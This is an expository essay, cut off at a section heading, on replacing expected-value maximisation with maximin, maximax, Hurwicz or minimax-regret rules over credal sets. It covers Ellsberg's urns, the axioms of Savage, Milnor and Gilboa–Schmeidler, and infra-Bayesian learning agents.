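# Worst-case, best-case and other alternatives to expected value as an agent's top-level decision rule

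## What does it mean to drop expected value at the top level, and what could replace it?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in, assigns each state a probability, assigns each outcome a utility (a number for how much the agent wants it), and weights the utilities by the probabilities. For an act a and a probability distribution P over states s,

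EU(a, P) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. The agent takes the act with the highest total. A Bayesian agent learns with the same equipment: it starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the hypotheses it considers possible, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

All of this assumes that the agent has a probability distribution P. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot, and uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability is still called Knightian uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn is a textbook case. It holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportion. An agent that will not assign a single probability to drawing red can allow every value from 0 to 1. If it then learns that at most 25 of the balls are red, it can lower the top of the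 range to 1/4. Such a set of distributions is called a *credal set* if it is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members).

Each distribution in a credal set gives every act an expected utility, and different acts may be best under different distributions. The *top level* is the step at which the agent has to choose an act despite these differences. An agent that drops expected value at the top level still takes expected values within each distribution, but uses some other rule where a Bayesian would average over the distributions.

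### Why an agent might lack a single prior

The theory of learning agents contains an argument, based on the size of the agent, against simply picking a prior and maximizing expected value under it.

The usual ideal of a Bayesian learner is AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, which begins with a distribution over all computable environments. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to show what is special about such an agent. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is smaller than it, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of it. Bayesian reasoning works by ruling out candidate models, but none of Emmy's candidates is true. AIXI is like Alexei. It does reasonably well in computable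 environments, but it is itself uncomputable, so no environment it considers could contain it. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that approximating AIXI would not be enough, because AIXI assumes that the world is in its hypothesis space, and an embedded agent faces problems different in kind from the one AIXI solves.

The difficulty would remain even if the agent were outside the environment, because the environment may still be harder to compute than the agent. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the real world would need an astronomically large number of states. Their first example is a household robot. Fixed probability distributions describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people in the house, who may also change their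 behaviour in response to what the robot did last week.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's exact hypotheses. It is harder to satisfy when the environment includes other agents. Suppose that Alice and Bob play a game whose rules both know, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, observe that a strategy which does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If Bob's strategy is outside H, Alice has excluded her actual opponent from the start. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is called the "grain of truth" problem, which they describe as still open.

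A false assumption of realizability sometimes does very little harm, but it can also make an agent's forecasts wrong for longer and longer stretches. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) considers an agent that assumes a sequence of heads and tails comes from independent flips of one coin, with all biases equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best the agent's hypotheses allow. If the runs instead double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, then at the end of each long run the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run. It corrects itself slowly, and because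 each run is twice as long as the last, it stays wrong for longer every time.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is a serious attempt to rescue the single prior. It constructs Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and whose hypotheses cover all computable universes. Using reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents reason consistently about other agents with the same powers, it proves that these agents' priors have a "grain of truth", meaning they give the true environment nonzero probability. So being part of the environment does not by itself rule out a well-founded prior. But these idealised agents start from a Solomonoff prior (a distribution over all programs that favours short ones), which no physical computer can evaluate exactly, so the complexity argument still applies to any agent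 that has to run on real hardware.

That argument shows only that an agent loses the usual reason to trust expected utility maximisation, which is that the truth has some weight in the prior and evidence will make it the most probable hypothesis. The agent can always write down some prior and maximise expected utility with it.

### Two levels

The alternative is to use *partial hypotheses*. A partial hypothesis constrains the environment to a set of distributions without fixing one, so it can be true of a world that the agent could never describe in full. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the August 2020 post in which Appel (who writes as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy launched their theory, gives the example "every other bit is a 0". An agent might learn this property even if the rest of the environment is too complex for it to learn.

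A slightly richer example shows the two levels. The environment is an infinite sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits come from flips of a coin that may be biased. The agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which another agent may be choosing. The top level has one branch for every possible setting of the odd bits, and the agent puts no probabilities on these branches. Inside each is a second level, with one branch for every possible bias of the coin, and the agent does put probabilities on these. An orthodox Bayesian would put a distribution on both levels and multiply them out into one, which would commit the agent to strong claims about the odd bits. For instance, a prior that treats them as fair flips gives probability one to the claim that half of them will be 1s in the long run.

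Suppose the agent's probabilities for the coin's bias average one half, and a ticket costing 1 unit pays 2.5 if a named bit is 1. A ticket on an even bit has an expected profit of 0.5 × 2.5 − 1 = 0.25. The odd bits don't affect this ticket, so its expected profit is the same in every top-level branch and the agent should buy it. A ticket on an odd bit earns 1.5 in some branches and loses 1 in others, and the agent can't average over them. An agent that assumes the worst refuses this ticket, while one that assumes the best buys it. The choice of top-level rule therefore matters only where the agent's ignorance bears on the decision.

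### The worst outcome and the worst distribution

Assuming the worst can mean two different things, and critics have often had the cruder one in mind. The statistician Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule into statistical decision theory in the 1940s. Sniedovich's *Wald's mighty maximin* sets out a form of the rule, *outcome maximin*, that uses no probabilities. The agent finds each act's worst payoff across all scenarios and takes the act whose worst payoff is highest. One of Sniedovich's tables, with four acts and ten scenarios, shows how badly this can go. One act always pays 3. The other three average about 450, but each has a single scenario in which it pays 0, 1 or 2, so outcome maximin selects the act that always pays 3.

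The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 with an even smaller example, which Sniedovich reproduces. Act A pays 100 if hypothesis H1 is true and 0 if H2 is true, while act B pays 1 either way. Outcome maximin selects B, and Arrow added that no number of observations would change this.

With a credal set, the verdict depends on what the agent knows. If q is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to H1, then A's lowest expected utility is 100q, and A beats B when q exceeds one per cent. An agent that puts H1 somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent values A at 20 and chooses it over B. Observations matter again, since they can narrow the set. The rule reduces to outcome maximin only when the credal set contains every distribution, including those that give the worst outcome probability 1. From here on, *maximin* means the rule over a credal set.

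### Four rules on one table

Let C be the credal set. Maximin scores an act by its lowest expected utility over C and takes the act with the highest score:

maximise over a: min { EU(a, P) : P in C }.

*Maximax* is the mirror image, in which the agent judges each act by the most favourable distribution:

maximise over a: max { EU(a, P) : P in C }.

The *Hurwicz rule*, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two. With a weight t between 0 and 1 on the worst case, it scores an act at

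t × min { EU(a, P) : P in C } + (1 − t) × max { EU(a, P) : P in C }.

Maximin is the case t = 1 and maximax the case t = 0. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that Hurwicz's notes deal with the whole family of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, including some whose weights vary with the gap between the two or with their ratio.

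*Minimax regret* goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 as a modification of Wald's rule. The regret of an act under P is how far it falls short of the best act available under P. The agent takes the act whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over a: max over P in C of [ max over b of EU(b, P) − EU(a, P) ].

Savage defined regret scenario by scenario, without probabilities; here distributions take the place of scenarios.

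Now take three acts and a credal set made up of two distributions, P1 and P2, and all their mixtures. An act's expected utility under a mixture lies between its values under P1 and P2, so its best and worst cases occur at P1 or P2. Its largest regret does too, so the mixtures need no separate treatment.

| Act | EU under P1 | EU under P2 | Worst case | Best case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
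| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Hedge | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Gamble | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

No act is better than another under both distributions, so the agent needs a rule for choosing when the distributions rank the acts differently. Maximin picks Safe, which has the highest minimum value, 4. Maximax picks Gamble, which has the highest maximum value, 10. Minimax regret compares each act with the best available value, which is 4 under P1 and 10 under P2. The regrets under P1 and P2 are 0 and 6 for Safe, 1 and 2 for Hedge, and 4 and 0 for Gamble, so this rule picks Hedge, whose largest regret is 2.

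Under the Hurwicz rule, Safe scores 4 for every t, Hedge scores 8 − 5t, and Gamble scores 10 − 10t. Gamble and Hedge tie at t = 0.4, and Hedge and Safe tie at t = 0.8. So the agent picks Gamble when t is below 0.4, Hedge when t is between 0.4 and 0.8, and Safe when t is above 0.8.

The weight t applies to whichever distribution is worst for the act in question, so it is not a probability of P1. An act worth 8 under P1 and 3 under P2 would get the same Hurwicz score as Hedge, but an expected-value agent would value the two acts differently unless it thought P1 and P2 equally likely.

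### Infra-Bayesianism and Shah's challenge

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning agents that hold partial hypotheses and evaluate each one by maximin. Most of its ideas are older. Kosoy and Pathak credit the term "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi and a general theory of such sets to Peter Walley, and economists had derived the maximin rule from axioms about preference by 1989. Kosoy and Appel connected these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts repeatedly and must learn from the results.

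The simplest version is a repeated game. In each round the agent picks an act x. The environment then picks any distribution it likes from the set h(x) that the true hypothesis h permits for that act, and the agent sees an outcome y drawn from it and collects a reward r(x, y). Kosoy and Pathak define the value of an act under h, and the value of h itself, as

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E[r(x, y)], and V = max over x of v(x).

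The agent does not know h at the start. Over T rounds, its *learning regret* is T × V minus its expected total reward, and a good learner keeps this small compared with T. The benchmark, T × V, is the total reward that an agent who knew h, but not the environment's choices within h, could secure in the worst case. Learning regret is largely unrelated to the regret in minimax regret.

Infra-Bayesian agents still assign probabilities to hypotheses, and they don't assume the worst about everything. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which presents the first working prototype of such an agent, distinguishes two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture has weights, and the agent averages over it as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture is a union without weights, and the agent takes the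 worst case over it. One kind of mixture can be nested inside the other. Suppose the agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis "P1 or P2, no telling which" and one half to the hypothesis "P2". On the table above, Safe is then worth 4, Hedge is worth half of 3 plus half of 8, or 5.5, and Gamble is worth half of 0 plus half of 10, or 5. The agent picks Hedge, even though it applies maximin inside each hypothesis.

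Credal sets are too simple a belief state for updating on evidence, so the theory replaces each distribution with an *a-measure*, which pairs an unnormalised probability measure with a constant. The constant is the value from branches that observation has ruled out. If m is the measure and b the constant, the a-measure gives a reward function f the value m(f) + b. An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures that is closed under certain operations, and the agent values a course of action at the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives it. An infradistribution that amounts to an ordinary credal set is called "crisp".

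Every part of this theory is built around the worst case. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether it has to be in a 2021 summary of the theory, which drew on an interview Kosoy had given to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment research. Shah thought the theory was real progress but saw nothing in it that required worst-case reasoning at the top level. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give all the same results if the other parts of the theory were modified to suit. He did not think risk aversion was enough to justify using the worst case, because human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning and none of the theory's results seemed to depend on risk aversion. He suggested that perhaps all that matters is to stop taking expected values at the top level, and that a wide variety of rules would work. The interesting task would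 then be to find out what separates the rules that work from those that do not.

Kosoy mainly replied that the worst case gives guarantees that the best case cannot. She and Appel both defended a connection with risk aversion.

One of Shah's claims could be true and another false, since risk aversion could be a poor reason for adopting a rule that is indispensable for other reasons. "The same results" must mean the same theorems, which show that the agent learns, updates coherently, and copes with problems in which the environment predicts its behaviour. It can't mean the same choices, because Safe and Gamble are about as far apart as the table allows. Whether another rule "works" therefore depends on which of expected value's functions it can take over.

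### The work of expected value

The first job is to rank acts. Expected value gives each act a number that depends on that act alone, so any two acts can be compared and adding a third doesn't change their order. The same is true of maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule, but under minimax regret an act's number also depends on which other acts are available. If the table gains a fourth act worth 10 under P1 and 0 under P2, the best available value under P1 rises from 4 to 10, and the largest regrets become 6 for Safe, 7 for Hedge and 10 for each of the other two. An agent using minimax regret then switches from Hedge to Safe because of an option it does not take.

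Second, a replacement for expected value must account for learning. If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability, its predictions converge on the truth along the course of action it actually follows. Gelb cites the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for this. A replacement needs a comparable result for the case where the agent's best hypothesis is true but describes only part of the environment.

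Updating and keeping to plans are separate requirements, but maximizing expected value satisfies both. A plan's expected utility is a sum over the observations the agent might make, with each branch weighted by its probability. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best option in its branch therefore carries out the plan it would have chosen at the outset, a property called *dynamic consistency*. Worst cases do not add in this way. A prospect worth 0 under distribution P1 and 10 under P2 has a worst case of 0, and so does one worth 10 under P1 and 0 under P2, yet the two together are worth 10 under either distribution. An agent that applies maximin to each branch separately may therefore reject part of a plan it judged best as a whole.

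Finally, expected value keeps an agent from accepting a sure loss. If an agent's utility is linear in money and it accepts only bets with an expected value of at least zero under one fixed distribution, no bookmaker can combine those bets into a package that loses in every state. The package's expected value is the sum of the bets' expected values, so it cannot be negative, as it would be if the package always lost. This proof relies on additivity, which maximin lacks, so showing the same for an agent with a different top-level rule requires a different proof.

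## Which assumptions about preference lead to each rule?

The statistician Dennis Lindley used to ask non-Bayesians which axiom they reject, since Bayesian probability follows from axioms and anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. *On rereading Savage* (2021) observes that this is not a simple request, because even courses in Bayesian statistics seldom cover the axioms. For the rules in the last section, though, decision theorists have fairly exact answers. They use *representation theorems*, which prove that an agent's preferences among acts satisfy a certain list of axioms if and only if the agent chooses by a certain rule, for some utility function and some probability distribution or credal set.

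### Savage's axioms

The best-known list of assumptions is Leonard Savage's, published in 1954. Ellsberg picks out four of its postulates in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The first is that the agent has a complete and transitive ordering of acts. The second is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts pay the same in some state, the size of that shared payoff does not affect the choice between them. The third rules out dominated acts. The fourth is that the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent would rather stake it on. If an agent satisfies all four, it ranks events as a probability distribution would, and further postulates turn that ranking into numerical probabilities.

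Savage argues for the sure-thing principle as follows. Suppose acts f and g pay the same if it rains, and the agent would prefer f if it knew that it wasn't going to rain. If it knew that it was going to rain, it would be indifferent between them. The agent should therefore prefer f even when it doesn't know whether it will rain, and this holds whatever amount both acts pay in the rain. Savage knew of no other such principle, except perhaps the assumption of an ordering, "that finds such ready acceptance".

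When an agent can also use lotteries with known chances, the same idea is called *independence*. The mixture af + (1 − a)h gives, in each state, f's outcome with probability a and h's outcome with probability 1 − a. Independence means that the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers af + (1 − a)h to ag + (1 − a)h, for every act h and every a strictly between 0 and 1. Expected utility satisfies independence because the expected utilities of both mixtures include the same term, (1 − a) × EU(h, P), which cancels when they are compared.

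### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Ellsberg's second urn is a direct test of the sure-thing principle. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the subject chooses between bets I and II, then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
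| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single prior fits both choices. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black. Preferring IV to III requires black-or-yellow to be more probable than red-or-yellow, and since yellow is in both, black must be more probable than red. Changing the utility of money does not remove the conflict, since every bet has the same two prizes.

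The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in a pair pay the same. The shared payoff still matters to the subject. Black and yellow have a known total, so adding a prize on yellow makes the chance of winning known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red.

Ellsberg put the choices to colleagues informally, without a controlled experiment, and let them reconsider in light of the axioms. Some, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Several stood by their violations after reflection, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. Hill (2018) reports in *Decision under Uncertainty* that later experiments confirmed the tendency to violate the axioms. This evidence makes independence a reasonable axiom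 to reconsider. It doesn't show that the choices are rational, and Gustafsson argues that they are not in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

Rules that consider only outcomes can't explain the choices either. All four bets have a worst outcome of $0 and a best outcome of $100, so maximin and Hurwicz rules applied to outcomes leave the agent indifferent. Minimax regret does too. Maximin and maximax do distinguish the bets when applied to expected utility over a credal set. Suppose the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3, and the prize has a utility of 1. Maximin then scores the four bets at 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which gives the common pattern. Maximax scores them at 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 2/3, which gives the reverse pattern, II over I and III over IV, which Ellsberg also found, though less often.

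### Milnor's comparison

The mathematician John Milnor made the first systematic comparison of the rules in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a research memorandum published in 1954. He considered an agent that knows nothing about which state is true, and represented its decision as a table with acts as rows, states as columns, and no probabilities. He therefore compared four rules in the versions that apply directly to outcomes: Wald's outcome maximin, Hurwicz's rule, Savage's minimax regret, and the *Laplace rule*, under which the agent treats all states as equally likely and maximises expected utility.

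| Axiom | Content | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz (t < 1) | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The ranking of acts is complete and transitive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Labels of acts and states are irrelevant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination | An act that is better in every state is preferred | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | Rankings carry over to the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
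| Linearity | The zero and unit of utility are irrelevant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | A new act leaves the ranking of the old ones alone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Special row adjunction | The same, but only for a new act that is dominated | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to one column changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of a column changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
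| Convexity | Of two equally good acts, neither beats their even mixture | yes | yes | no | yes |

Every rule violates some condition. The Laplace rule violates column duplication, so its verdict depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two acts worth (8, 2) and (1, 7) in two states. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first act wins. If the agent splits the second state in two, the acts become (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), with averages of 4 and 5. The second act now wins, although only the description of the problem has changed.

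Outcome maximin violates column linearity, a close relative of the sure-thing principle, because adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state can change which act it selects. Of the acts (0, 3) and (1, 1), it selects the second, whose worst payoff is 1. Adding 5 to both acts' payoffs in the first state turns them into (5, 3) and (6, 1). Both worst payoffs are now in the second state, and the rule selects the first act, whose worst payoff is 3.

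Minimax regret respects column linearity, since a constant added to a whole column leaves every shortfall as it was. It pays for this with its dependence on the menu, which the fourth act in the last section illustrated. If an agent compares acts two at a time, the same dependence can send its preferences round in a circle:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
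| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, A falls short of B by at most 1 and B falls short of A by 2 in the second state, so the agent chooses A. The same calculation leads it to choose B over C and C over A. If all three are available, each has a largest regret of 2, so the agent is indifferent. The ordering axiom therefore holds within any one menu but not across menus.

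A new option can reasonably change an agent's choice among the existing ones if it carries information. For example, a diner who sees unusual dishes on the menu of an unfamiliar restaurant may conclude that the kitchen is good and order the steak instead of the fish. But under minimax regret, a new option can change the choice even when it carries no information. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls the rule a "non-starter" for this reason. That judgment may be too harsh for an agent whose menu never changes, but the problem is serious for any agent that has to compare plans before it knows what other options it will have.

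### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Milnor's agent is completely ignorant, while a subject in front of Ellsberg's urn knows that a third of the balls are red. Maximin over a credal set needs a theorem of its own, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, keep most of the axioms of expected utility. The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. They are monotonic: if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g. And the agent is not indifferent between all acts. In place of independence there are two axioms:

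- *Certainty-independence.* The agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers af + (1 − a)h to ag + (1 − a)h, for every *constant* act h, meaning an act with the same outcome in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of the two at least as much as either.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all of these if and only if it ranks acts by maximin over some credal set C, with utilities given by some function u. The set C is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The agent's preferences therefore determine its credal set, just as they determine its prior under Savage's axioms.

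Ellsberg's urn shows why h has to be constant. Let h be a bet on yellow. An even mixture of II and h has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, half of the 2/3 that black and yellow share. An even mixture of I and h has a chance of winning anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. An agent that dislikes unknown chances can therefore prefer I to II but prefer the mixture containing II, because h hedges the bet on black. Full independence forbids this pattern. A constant act can't serve as a hedge because mixing it in adds the same amount to expected utility under every distribution.

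The proof shows what each axiom contributes. Ordinary expected utility theory, applied to constant acts, supplies u. Every other act is exactly as good as some constant act, which gives it a value. Let I(x) be the value of an act whose utilities across the states are x. Certainty-independence implies that I(x + c) = I(x) + c for any constant c, and that I(kx) = kI(x) for any positive k. Uncertainty aversion adds

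I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y).

So a package of acts can be worth more than the sum of its parts, like the two prospects in the last section, which each had a worst case of 0 but were worth 10 together. For any I with these properties and any x, a standard separation theorem gives a distribution whose expectation equals I at x and is never below I elsewhere. The credal set is built from these distributions, and I is the lowest expectation over that set.

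### The mirror image

This proof uses uncertainty aversion only for that last inequality. Suppose an agent satisfies all the other axioms and the reverse of uncertainty aversion, so that whenever it is indifferent between f and g, it likes a mixture of them at most as much as either. Imagine a second agent with exactly opposite preferences, which prefers f to g whenever the first prefers g to f. Its preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous, and they still satisfy certainty-independence and monotonicity (since its preferences over outcomes are reversed too). They also satisfy uncertainty aversion, because the reversal means it likes a mixture at least as much as either act. The theorem therefore applies to the second agent, which ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some credal set C, with a utility function v. The first agent ranks acts by the negative of that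 minimum, which is the *maximum* over C of expected utility with utility function −v, so it follows maximax.

An agent that satisfies both versions of the axiom is indifferent to mixing, so the inequality becomes an equation, C shrinks to a single distribution, and the rule reduces to expected utility. The remaining axioms are equally compatible with the worst-case and best-case rules, so as far as preferences go, Shah was right that nothing else in the structure forces the worst case. These axioms do not address whether a learning agent has some further reason to choose the worst-case rule.

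A similar symmetry appears under complete ignorance. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, keep Savage's independence and column duplication, add a strong dominance axiom and insensitivity to the scale of utility, and weaken transitivity. Exactly three rules satisfy these assumptions: the cautious protective criterion, its bold mirror image, and a neutral combination of the two.

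### Is there a good argument for uncertainty aversion?

The usual argument for the axiom is that mixing options is a way to hedge. In Hill's version, an agent is indifferent between two bets on disjoint events. It can instead have half the prize if either event occurs, and then it no longer matters which one does. An agent that dislikes uncertainty can only find this hedge attractive, but one that likes uncertainty would find it unattractive for the same reason, so the argument describes the axiom without giving a reason to adopt it.

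A more promising argument against maximax concerns randomisation, but it counts equally against maximin. The argument is that if an agent is indifferent between f and g and lets a coin decide, it will end up with f or g anyway, so the toss can't be worse or better than either. On Ellsberg's urn, maximax assigns 2/3 to a bet on black and 2/3 to a bet on yellow, but only 1/3 to a toss between them. Maximin assigns 0 to each bet and 1/3 to the toss. If accepted, the argument leads to indifference between mixtures and their parts, and so to a single prior.

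A defender of maximin can answer that the coin is useful because it makes the chance of winning 1/3 whatever the urn contains. (Ellsberg did not let his subjects choose a colour freely, because they could have used a coin in this way.) A defender of maximax can reply that the coin also removes a possible chance of 2/3. Hurwicz's defenders similarly argued that an optimist may like each of two acts for its possible high returns, which a mixture would dilute. The condition I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y) is reasonable for an agent that wants protection against the contents of the urn, but it does not follow from consistency.

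The only remaining evidence is the choices themselves, and they support a weaker conclusion than maximin. If an agent applies the Hurwicz rule to Ellsberg's urn with weight t on the worst case, bet I scores 1/3 and bet II scores (1 − t) × 2/3, so the agent prefers I whenever t is above one half. The agent prefers IV to III under the same condition. The majority's choices therefore show only that people give the worst case more than half the weight.

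Other choices count against the axiom. Hill reports that with ten possible colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on an urn of unknown composition to betting on one with known, equal proportions. Maximin can't accommodate this if the agent treats the colours alike, because some distribution in its credal set must then give the chosen colour a probability of 1/10 or less. A Hurwicz agent that considers every composition possible values the unknown bet at 1 − t however many colours there are. With two colours it prefers the known urn if t is above 0.5, and with ten it prefers the unknown urn if t is below 0.9, so any t between 0.5 and 0.9 fits both patterns. People's choices don't settle what is rational, but an advocate of maximin who appeals to the two-colour pattern should also explain the ten-colour one.

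### Axioms for Hurwicz rules

Hurwicz's own axioms, like Milnor's, concern a completely ignorant agent. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents a version with four axioms. First, preferences are reflexive and transitive. Second, an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and an act that is better in every state is better overall. Third, it makes no difference which states carry which payoffs. Fourth, if each of two acts has the same payoff in two states, merging those states does not affect the comparison between the acts. Together, these axioms imply that only an act's best and worst payoffs matter.

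To prove this for three states, let m be the worst payoff and M the best. The acts (m, m, M) and (M, M, m) each have the same payoff in the first two states, so the agent can merge those states and compare (m, M) with (M, m). These are equally good because they differ only in which state has which payoff. Hence (m, m, M) is as good as (M, M, m), which can be rearranged as (m, M, M). Any act (m, n, M) with n between m and M is at least as good as (m, m, M) and no better than (m, M, M), so it is as good as both, and the middle payoff makes no difference.

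This result contradicts a natural principle. The act (m, M, M) is better than (m, m, M) in one state and never worse, so it seems that the agent should prefer it. Gustafsson proves that no rule can combine this stronger dominance principle with transitivity, symmetry between states, indifference to splitting states, and row adjunction. He concludes that every plausible rule for complete ignorance will depend on how the agent divides the possibilities into states, which removes the main objection to the Laplace rule.

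*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes a different repair, giving a weight to every rank of payoff, from worst to best, instead of only the two extremes. Under one of its axioms, if a is as good as b and a′ is as good as b′, then a + a′ is as good as b + b′. This is too strong when combined with symmetry between states. Symmetry makes (0, 1) as good as (1, 0), so adding (0, 1) to each makes (0, 2) as good as (1, 1). That holds only if the two ranks have equal weight, so the axioms lead to the Laplace rule.

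Credal sets can avoid the conflict with dominance. If every distribution in the set gives every state positive probability, an act that is better in one state and never worse has a higher expected utility under each distribution. Its lowest and highest expected utilities across the set are therefore both higher, so it ranks higher under maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule. The conflict comes from allowing distributions that give some state zero probability.

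Over a credal set, the Hurwicz rule with a fixed t satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except, in general, uncertainty aversion. But the remaining axioms do not single it out. As Hill notes, economists have also studied versions in which the weight varies with the act. An agent's choices also do not always reveal its weight. With only two states, an agent that lets the probability of the first range from 0.3 to 0.7 and follows maximin values a unit bet on either state at 0.3. An agent that lets the probability range from 0 to 1 and uses the Hurwicz rule with t = 0.7 assigns the same value to each bet, and the two agents agree on every other act as well. In the two-state case, a moderately cautious Hurwicz agent therefore makes the same choices as a maximin agent with a narrower credal set.

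The difference can appear when there are three states. If every distribution is possible, a Hurwicz agent scores (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) at 1 − t each, and their even mixture, (0, 1/2, 1/2), at (1 − t)/2. For any t below 1, it prefers either act to the mixture. This preference violates uncertainty aversion and is also why the rule fails convexity in Milnor's table.

### Binmore's argument for equal weights

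Binmore argues that a rational agent has no freedom in choosing t, which must be one half. His agent has reliable probabilities for some events and then meets others. In his example, a blind anthropologist from Mars sits at a roulette table and learns by listening that low and high numbers each come up half the time. Then a new player starts betting on odd numbers. The event "odd and low" falls within "low", so its probability is at most 1/2, and it contains no possible event that she has measured, so her lower bound is 0. Binmore considers scoring such an event at t times the lower bound plus 1 − t times the upper. (His own symbol, α, is the weight on the upper bound.)

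Binmore fixes the weight by comparing two gambles, which involve three fair coins and an event E about which the agent knows nothing. In the first, coin 1 decides whether the agent wins if E does not occur, and coin 2 decides if it does. In the second, coin 3 decides in either case. Binmore postulates that the agent should be indifferent between the gambles, which is hard to dispute, since a fair coin decides the outcome of each whether or not E occurs.

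The second gamble is worth 1/2. In the first, the agent is certain to win if coins 1 and 2 both land heads and certain to lose if both land tails, so the bounds on its chance of winning are 1/4 and 3/4. The first gamble's score is therefore t/4 + 3(1 − t)/4, which equals 1/2 only when t = 1/2. Binmore's proof uses wider bounds, 0 and 1 in this case, which don't account for the tosses on which the two coins agree. Both pairs of bounds have the same midpoint, so his conclusion about the Hurwicz weight still holds.

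But the argument depends on describing each event only by an upper and a lower bound. The bounds of 1/4 and 3/4 allow E to be correlated with the coins, for instance by occurring exactly when coin 2 lands tails. An agent with a credal set can exclude this by admitting only distributions under which the coins are independent of E. Under each of these, the value of the first gamble is 1/2 × P(not E) + 1/2 × P(E) = 1/2. The worst and best cases are therefore equal, so the agent is indifferent between the gambles, as Binmore requires, for any weight t from 0 to 1.

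## Does a worst-case agent differ from an expected-value agent with a gloomy prior?

A maximin agent chooses Safe from the table of Safe, Hedge and Gamble. So does an expected-value agent that is certain of P1, because the three acts are worth 4, 3 and 0 under P1. If a matching prior always existed, dropping expected value as the top-level rule would change very little, since the agent could make the same choices by averaging over a pessimistic prior. Whether a matching prior exists depends on whether the agent can randomise and how many decisions the prior has to cover.

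### A single decision

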